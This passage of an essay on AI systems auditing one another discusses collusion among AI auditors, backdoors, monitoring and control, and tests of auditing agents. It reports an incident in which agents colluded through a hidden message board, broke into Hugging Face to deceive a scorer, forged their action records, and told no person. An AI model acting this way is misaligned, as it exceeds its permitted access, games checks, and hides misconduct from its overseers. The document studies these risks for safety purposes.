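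Karnofsky thinks AIs may be good auditors because they resemble the systems they audit and can spot chances to deceive that a person would overlook. He also sees a risk that regular audits will train those systems to deceive people more skilfully.

"Reward" has a definite meaning in Karnofsky's version, because training adjusts an AI's weights towards behaviour that scores well. Brin writes as if an AI will want processing power in the way a person wants money, which may not be true. But in Karnofsky's version, the same company can control both the auditor and the AI being audited. The auditor could help that company discover a misaligned goal, but if the company's leaders were abusing the AI, they could switch the auditor off, so an auditor meant to guard against such abuse has to be accountable to someone outside the company.

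*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objects that his tools are too similar to those people have used to build institutions, few of which have reduced the risk of human extinction. This is a good reason not to assume that checks and balances always work. But some institutions do catch wrongdoing, and their design suggests what AI auditors would need.

### What makes audits between agencies work

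Seventy American federal bodies have an inspector general, an official who looks for waste, fraud and abuse. Congress gave one to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976 because investigators had found mismanagement and weak internal auditing there, and it extended the system to other agencies in 1978 (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2026). Four features help inspectors general do their job: separate appointment and reporting, a legal right to records, consequences for the agency, and an authority above both the inspector and the agency.

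The US president appoints the inspectors general of the larger departments, with the Senate's consent, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Thirty of the seventy inspectors general have a weaker position, because the head of the body they audit appoints them. An AI auditor could easily send its findings to a regulator and the developer at the same time. Separate appointment is harder to copy, because an AI's behaviour comes from its training, and whoever can retrain the auditor has more influence over it than an agency head has over a human inspector. A developer's own model would therefore make a poor independent auditor even if a regulator selected it. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the competitor gains if the audited model looks bad.

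The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* gives inspectors general access, with narrow exceptions, to all of an agency's records about the programmes they oversee, and lets them subpoena documents from people outside the federal government. An AI auditor would need similar access to logs, training records and perhaps weights, but organisations such as METR and Apollo Research see such material only because AI companies have agreed to show it to them. Companies might be more willing to agree if the auditor were an AI, because its operator could erase its memory of everything it read once it had delivered its report, including trade secrets that a human auditor would remember. If the auditor runs on the developer's machines, outsiders also need a way to confirm that nobody has tampered with it.

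Inspectors general have limited power to punish. Many of their investigators can make arrests, but the agency's head decides what to do about an audit. The head has six months to decide and a year from the report to finish acting. After that, the inspector general lists any unfinished matter in regular reports to Congress until the agency deals with it. Exposure matters to an agency because Congress controls its money. An AI may not care about exposure, though its developer can retrain or withdraw it and a regulator could fine the developer. But retraining an AI whenever an auditor catches a fault may teach it to hide the fault, a danger that Apollo Research raised about ordinary training.

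Congress, the president and the courts stand above both the agency and the inspector general, but they don't always protect the inspector general. The U.S. Code requires the president to give Congress written reasons 30 days before removing one, and a 2022 law requires a "substantive rationale" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without this notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law, but did not reinstate those who had sued. The Supreme Court has since made it easier for presidents to dismiss some other officials by striking down job protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

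When AI systems audit one another, the authority above auditor and subject has to be people who can restrict, retrain or switch off either one. Developers can do this today with the models they host. The other three conditions depend on this one, because a right to see records is of little use if nobody can enforce it.

### Diversity and number

Suppose each auditor misses 20% of the faults in a system. If three auditors miss faults independently, 0.8% of the faults (0.2³) will be missed by all three.

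Now suppose that 10% of the faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because nothing in their training resembled them, and that each auditor independently misses 11.1% of the rest. Each auditor still misses 20% overall, but the share that all three miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10.1%. That is more than twelve times as many, and nobody could have predicted it by testing the auditors one at a time.

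Adding auditors of the same kind barely helps, since even a hundred of them would together miss 10% of faults. A fourth auditor that misses half of all faults, but does so independently of the others, would cut the share missed by all of them from 10.1% to about 5.1%. A mediocre auditor of a different kind can therefore reduce missed faults more than many good auditors of the same kind.

This calculation treats faults as accidents. An AI that knows what its auditors overlook can deliberately misbehave only in those ways, and they will miss all of it. A diverse group of auditors helps here too, because the AI will find it harder to predict what the group will notice.

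Extra auditors also raise more false alarms. If three auditors each wrongly object to 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, at least one will object to about 14% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95³). People who have to investigate every alarm may start to ignore them.

### Four hard cases

Two copies of one model are the easiest pair to set up but the least diverse. A second copy can still catch occasional mistakes, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, for example, one copy of Mythos Preview screened reports from other copies. But both copies share any fault in the weights. If a phrase triggers a backdoor in the subject, the auditor may read that phrase in the subject's records and misbehave too.

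Two models from different companies have different weights, but they may have learned from many of the same web pages, and sometimes from each other's output. Souly and colleagues needed so few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that someone who put such documents on the public web might compromise both the auditor and the model it audits. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models are diverse, and it is better to measure how often they make the same mistakes, as researchers have begun to do.

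A weaker AI can catch a stronger one's misbehavior when checking the work is easier than doing it. An AI that couldn't write a complicated program may still run it and see that it deletes files. People can also help the auditor by giving it more time or fuller records. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, suggests going back over old records once better auditors exist, and examining some of an AI's work with perhaps a hundred times the usual effort. An AI that expects such a review has a reason to behave now, unless it expects to be beyond human control by then. A weak auditor will still miss harm that it can't understand, such as a subtle flaw planted in original research.

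Independent auditing by equals is impossible when one company's AI is so far ahead that no rival can check it. The company's older models are weaker than the new one, and a copy of the new one would share its faults. The company could train a second advanced model by a different method, but it would control both. Brin's scheme therefore needs several developers to stay close in capability, which is the kind of race that Bostrom feared.

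### Whether the auditors would collude

Even capable and varied auditors are useless if they agree to keep quiet. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, imagines a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children reward informers from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The page argues that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. It notes that models can already send one another secret messages, even when trained separately, and that a monitor clever enough to understand such tricks may also be clever enough to betray people. The temptation would be greatest if people asked the AIs to help solve the alignment problem, because success would end any misaligned AI's chance of taking control.

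Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can design a group of AIs so that collusion is difficult. Drexler's later post, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, repeats the conditions:

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number | There are few AIs | There are many |
| Defectors | The plot works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
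| Similarity | The AIs have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes only through limited channels |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see what others did | Each decision is made once and is hard to observe |
| Knowledge | They all know these circumstances | They lack that knowledge |

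Drexler points out that developers have other reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Someone who wants good answers will naturally ask several different systems and have others criticise the results.

If one auditor with checkable evidence can expose a plot, every plotter has to rely on all the others to keep quiet. Suppose each auditor has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 35% with ten auditors and about 0.5% with fifty. But if the auditors are so alike that they all make the same decision, the chance stays at 90% however many there are.

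Drexler's conditions conflict with Brin's. Under Brin's, a registered AI has a lasting reputation and repeatedly deals with the same rivals, who can see how it behaved last time. This lets it build trust with people, but also with the AIs it is supposed to expose. Under Drexler's, an AI forgets each case before starting the next, so it is harder to recruit into a plot, though punishing it makes little sense.

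Drexler's approach suits systems that assess one plan or answer at a time. It would be much harder to apply to AI agents that work together for weeks, because they need to remember and communicate to do their jobs. Mutual auditing is therefore most promising while people still control what the auditors remember and whom they can contact. Drexler's design does not overcome the objection about AIs that can take what they want by force.

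### Programs that can read one another

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that AGIs able to inspect one another's minds would help keep one another ethical. Game theory suggests that inspection could just as easily help them collude.

Suppose two AIs each know of a serious fault in the other. An AI gains 3 points for reporting the other's fault and loses 5 if the other reports its own. The table shows the first AI's points, then the second's:

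| | Second keeps quiet | Second reports |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps quiet | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| First reports | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both therefore report, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it works in people's favour because both faults come to light.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how the outcome can change when each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both AIs submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep quiet. Otherwise, report." The two programs match, so they keep quiet and each AI gets 0. If one AI submits a different program, the other AI's program reports it, and the AI that deviated gets −2 at best. Neither AI gains by changing its program,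 so people never hear about either fault.

The same kind of promise can support honest auditing. Suppose two AIs audit each other, and a thorough audit takes 1 point of effort from the auditor but is worth 3 points to the subject, because somebody can then correct its mistakes. Each AI would like to receive a thorough audit without performing one, so both may do careless work. If each submits a program that audits thoroughly only when the other's program is identical, both audit thoroughly and each gains 2 points overall. Tennenholtz proved that programs like these can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure by itself, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone else.

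Changing the rewards has limited benefit. If a report earned 6 points instead of 3, each AI would get 1 point when both reported, more than the 0 each gets when both stay silent. But two AIs could then gain points by committing faults for each other to report.

Tennenholtz's simplest program is fragile, because one extra space in the other program is enough to stop it from cooperating. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, studied programs that instead look for a proof of what the other program will do. One cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will cooperate.

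Two such programs cooperate if the permitted proof length is great enough. By reading the code, each can prove that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns that "if" statement into a proof that they will cooperate, and both programs find it. By the same reasoning in reverse, two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will refuse end up refusing each other. A person who read both kinds of program could easily predict the wrong results, because the first kind seems likely to wait for each other and refuse, while the second sounds friendlier. "Cooperate" could also mean either auditing honestly or covering up.

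Modern AI models are not programs of this kind, and nobody can prove much about a model's behaviour from its weights. But two copies of a model could confirm that their weights match by comparing fingerprints, without understanding the weights. If they also knew each other's instructions, they could make something like Tennenholtz's deal. Two different models would have to understand each other far better before either could rely on the other's promise to audit honestly. Letting AIs inspect one another may therefore help copies of a model collude before it helps different models commit to honest audits.

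People would be safer if they could read whatever the AIs can read about one another. If an AI's code contained a promise not to report another AI's misconduct, people who could read the code would have evidence against both. If only the AIs understand the code, inspection gives them a way to make deals, and people learn nothing from it.

### Who audits the auditor

If every auditor needs an auditor, the chain of auditors never ends. Inspectors general avoid this partly by checking one another. Since 1988 the law has required outside reviews of their audit work, and other inspectors general periodically review how each office uses its law enforcement powers. A committee investigates allegations against inspectors general themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service. No office is at the top, and Congress can oversee all of them.

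AI systems could also audit one another in a circle. This would catch a single bad auditor, but not a fault they all share or an agreement among them to keep quiet, so people would still have to check something for themselves.

One way to test an AI auditor is to plant known faults. If people hide 100 backdoors in test models and an auditor reports 95 of them, it has shown that it can find backdoors of that kind and will report them, at least in tests. It may do worse on other kinds. The test also fails if the auditor can tell planted faults from real ones, because a dishonest auditor could report the planted ones and conceal the rest.

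Another way to check an auditor is to recheck a random sample of its decisions. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a day and an auditor examines them all. A second AI rechecks a random 1% of the auditor's decisions, or 10,000, and people recheck a random 1% of those, or 100. If the first auditor covers up 1,000 bad actions a day, the second will find about ten of them. If the second auditor is dishonest too, people will find a covered-up action about once every ten days, provided that they choose the sample themselves. The chain of auditors can therefore end with people, who have time to do their share of the checking. But they may be slow to discover a conspiracy, and they would probably miss a single catastrophic action.

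### Whether people could judge the dispute

An AI auditor will eventually accuse another AI of wrongdoing, and the accused AI will deny it. If both AIs are more capable than the people in charge, those people will be in a position that Karnofsky compares to that of an eight-year-old who has to decide which of two adults is lying.

People can judge a dispute between AIs more capable than they are if it comes down to something simple. For example, an AI that claims to have found a security flaw can supply an attack, and people can see whether the attack works without understanding how the AI found it.

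*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed extending this to harder questions by having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Suppose, for example, that two AIs disagree about the sum of a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks each for the totals of the first half and the second half. If their overall sums differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks that half and repeats the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done only a few dozen additions, and the AI that gave correct totals throughout has won.

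Many important disputes can't be broken down into facts that a judge can easily check. An auditor might claim that a research plan contains subtle sabotage, or that an AI's good behaviour is an act. The judge would then have to weigh arguments, and might side with the more persuasive AI.

People can learn something from a dispute between AIs even if they can't follow the arguments. If one AI accuses another and neither backs down, at least one of them is mistaken or dishonest, so people shouldn't rely on both. Karnofsky adds that if people were overwhelmed by disputes they couldn't settle, that would be good evidence of a serious misalignment problem. People could respond by pausing whatever is in dispute until they understand it better.

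A rule like that would let either AI block the other with a false accusation, and a company in a close race would be tempted to ignore it. It would be too disruptive for everyday work, but it makes sense for rare, irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that might be dangerous.

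## How well AI auditors have worked so far

The clearest results so far come from tests with planted faults. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports such tests on three agents the company built.

### Finding planted faults

The first agent investigates a model by talking to it, analysing data and using tools that look at the model's internal activity. Anthropic gave it much the same task as the human teams in the hidden-objectives experiment, which was to find a secret goal that a model's trainers had taught it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent, working alone under realistic conditions, succeeded 13% of the time. Combining findings from many runs raised this to 42%.

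Combining many runs worked no better than four independent runs would have. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one of four runs would find it 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the runs tended to miss the same things, or the agent that combined them couldn't always tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Most of the human teams had succeeded, so the agent was not yet a substitute for them.

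The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that researchers name, such as flattery. Anthropic found that 88% of the agent's tests measured what they were supposed to. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also found some that nobody had planted, including Claude 4's tendency to enter what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state.

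In 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a shared set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. Tools that worked well by themselves did not always help an agent that had to decide when to use them. Models were also harder to audit when their trainers had worked harder to stop them from confessing, as a developer with something to hide would probably do.

Anthropic has also tested a shortened version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent examined five models without knowing which three Anthropic had trained to sabotage its internal work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Anthropic concluded that such an audit can catch an overt saboteur. It deliberately made the test easy by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Failure would therefore have been alarming, but the result is little evidence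 that the audit would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

### Petri

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that lets anyone run this kind of audit. It works in four steps:

1. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, for example whether a model will lie to its user to finish a task.
2. An auditor model invents a realistic situation and holds a long conversation with the model under test.
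3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery.
4. People read the transcripts with the worst scores.

As a first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 leading models. Some results concerned whistleblowing, which matters for mutual auditing because an AI auditor has to know what is worth reporting. Models sometimes tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A model that reports things because they are presented like a scandal, even when they do no harm, will waste the time of whoever reads its reports.

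In this design, the judge's scores determine which transcripts people read. A person will soon notice if the judge scores a harmless transcript as dangerous, but probably nobody will look at a dangerous one that it scores as harmless. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the transcripts the judge passed.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new scenarios and changes that make the invented situations more realistic, so that models are less likely to notice they are being tested. This work will probably need repeating, because more capable models are likely to be better at noticing tests and developers can read the published scenarios.

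Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Because the tool is open, outsiders can use other companies' models as auditor and judge, which reduces the risk that these share the faults of the model being tested. Anthropic has since given up control of Petri. According to documentation quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used*, it is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs, which works on evaluation software, and a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

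### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. This is the closest that leading developers have come to auditing one another. Anthropic's AI auditing agents did some of the testing of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested models that the other had already released, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (LLMBase, *OpenAI Anthropic Safety Evaluation Results*, 2025). OpenAI looked at whether the Claude models obeyed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. Anthropic concentrated on flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the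 ability to undermine safety tests and oversight (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025).

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. This finding is more believable than most of what companies publish about safety, because Anthropic gained nothing by reporting it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model from either company except o3 had some trouble with flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models good at resisting jailbreaks.

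OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. OpenAI's own models answered more often and were wrong more often. A company that tested only its own models might easily assume that their balance between refusing and guessing was the natural one.

The exercise had serious limits. Neither company inspected the other's training data or unreleased models, so neither could have found a hidden goal by the methods that worked best for the human teams. The tests took place in invented situations, and each company designed its tests around its own models. The results also went out of date quickly, because by the time OpenAI published them it had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially less prone to flattering users and making up facts.

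Both companies called the exercise a pilot, but no second exchange appears to have followed. Researchers can still use Petri on a rival's public models without asking, though they can't switch off the rival's safeguards.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A rival's model is most useful as an auditor if it makes different mistakes from the model it audits. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong answers will agree a third of the time.

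| Set of results | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Choosing them as independent auditors because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

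Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but on HELM, sharing a company raised their agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Expected agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than sharing a company (about 7) or a basic design (about 8). Choosing models from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but two very accurate models may still share many mistakes.

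Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. The difficulty is that two accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

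Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong answer. The expected agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Models with unrelated mistakes score 0, and the maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues use the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice, so two models count as similar if both split their probability almost evenly between the same answers.

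One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The cause is unknown, though overlapping training data is a natural explanation.

#### Judges and their favourites

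The same researchers tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Thirty-nine models answered questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The models also took the questions in multiple-choice form, which measured their ability independently of the judges.

The largest of three judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family marked 71% of answers correct for the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study and 67% for a model from Meta, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. More generally, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy.

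This can happen without anything like loyalty, because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one will mark it correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found the corresponding pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An auditor with the same misconception as the model it audits will likewise report, without any deception, that nothing is wrong.

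A weaker model can also help a stronger one when the two make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained small models on 15 language tasks, then used their answers to train larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained more when their mistakes before training were less similar to the small model's. This experiment tested teaching rather than auditing, but it supports the earlier suggestion that a mediocre auditor can be worth having if it differs from the model it audits.

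Neither paper measured whether auditors overlook the same misconduct. Two models could share many mistakes about chemistry and still notice different signs of sabotage. A more direct test would give several companies' models the same set of planted faults and count the faults that every model missed. Until somebody does that on current models, it is safer to assume that auditors miss many of the same faults than to multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

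### What the agents did in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had an unplanned chance to report one another. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

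OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they could all use the same internal store of software packages. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave messages there in folder names. OpenAI had wiped an earlier set of such messages two days before. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

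Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have passed by handing in those flags, because OpenAI had not set up any check on how they were obtained. But the agents wrongly believed that a scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject flags calculated this way. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

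About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part, and another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

None of the agents told a person. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases where an agent considered it. Some of those agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. One agent that found an exposed private key posted a warning on the message board, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell.

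The agents supervised one another, but for the group's purposes. They invented commands for pausing or vetoing a plan, and these sometimes worked. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Brin wanted AIs to have verifiable identities so that people could hold them responsible, but here the identities helped agents coordinate without people's knowledge.

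Individual incentives did not break up the group either. OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, yet some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the others. One agent hesitated to give up a large remaining budget but agreed after others pressed it. METR did not notice agents free-riding on the group's work, which usually weakens human conspiracies.

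Most of the conditions Drexler expected to make collusion easy were present. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they could talk freely, they worked together for days, and the plan didn't need everyone's consent. Their large number didn't protect against collusion, because they were so alike.

This is strong evidence that people can't rely on AI agents to report misconduct they happen to see, but weaker evidence about auditors, because nobody had told these agents to watch for wrongdoing, rewarded them for reporting it or given them a channel for doing so. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. A developer could safely repeat the situation with a few agents assigned as auditors, preferably running on another company's model, and see whether they report the misconduct. It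 isn't obvious that they would, because models have shielded other models in some other tests.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

### AI agents as investigators

The investigation also tested AI auditing on a real case instead of a planted one. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to many millions of tokens, so the team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

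METR says it could not have done such an investigation in the time available without the AI agents' help, but that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

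The search for agents that had thought of alerting people returned ten cases, of which between four and seven were false alarms. People could check those ten by hand, but it was much harder to know what a search had missed. Another search, for agents that had falsified the record of their own actions, found 96 but missed the agent that had founded the message board, which the investigators knew had falsified its record.

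One episode shows how a second auditor can make matters worse. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the attacker had approval from the message board. Both auditors had adopted the attackers' point of view. Either account would have misled a person who had not read the transcript, and the agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

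GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of investigator because copies of it had joined the attack. METR found no sign that it lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The investigators also worried that reading thousands of messages about cooperation among agents might make the model more inclined to protect those agents. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

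The investigators got their most dependable results on questions they could turn into a concrete test. To check whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They had no comparable way to check a summary of an agent's motives.

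They also had to consider whether the records were genuine. Agents on the board had developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. All the ones METR found were small, obvious trials, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to find. An AI auditor that depends on such records needs them to come from a system the audited agents can't access.

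OpenAI decided which questions and dates the investigators could cover, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every important removal. METR also acknowledges that, in drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. The agreements on embedded evaluators came later, so the investigation was an early case of both outside review and AI auditing.

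Much of what the investigators learned came from the agents' written reasoning, the notes that a model produces for itself as it works. The agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no effort to disguise this reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI reports that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor, so investigators may learn less from it in the next such incident.
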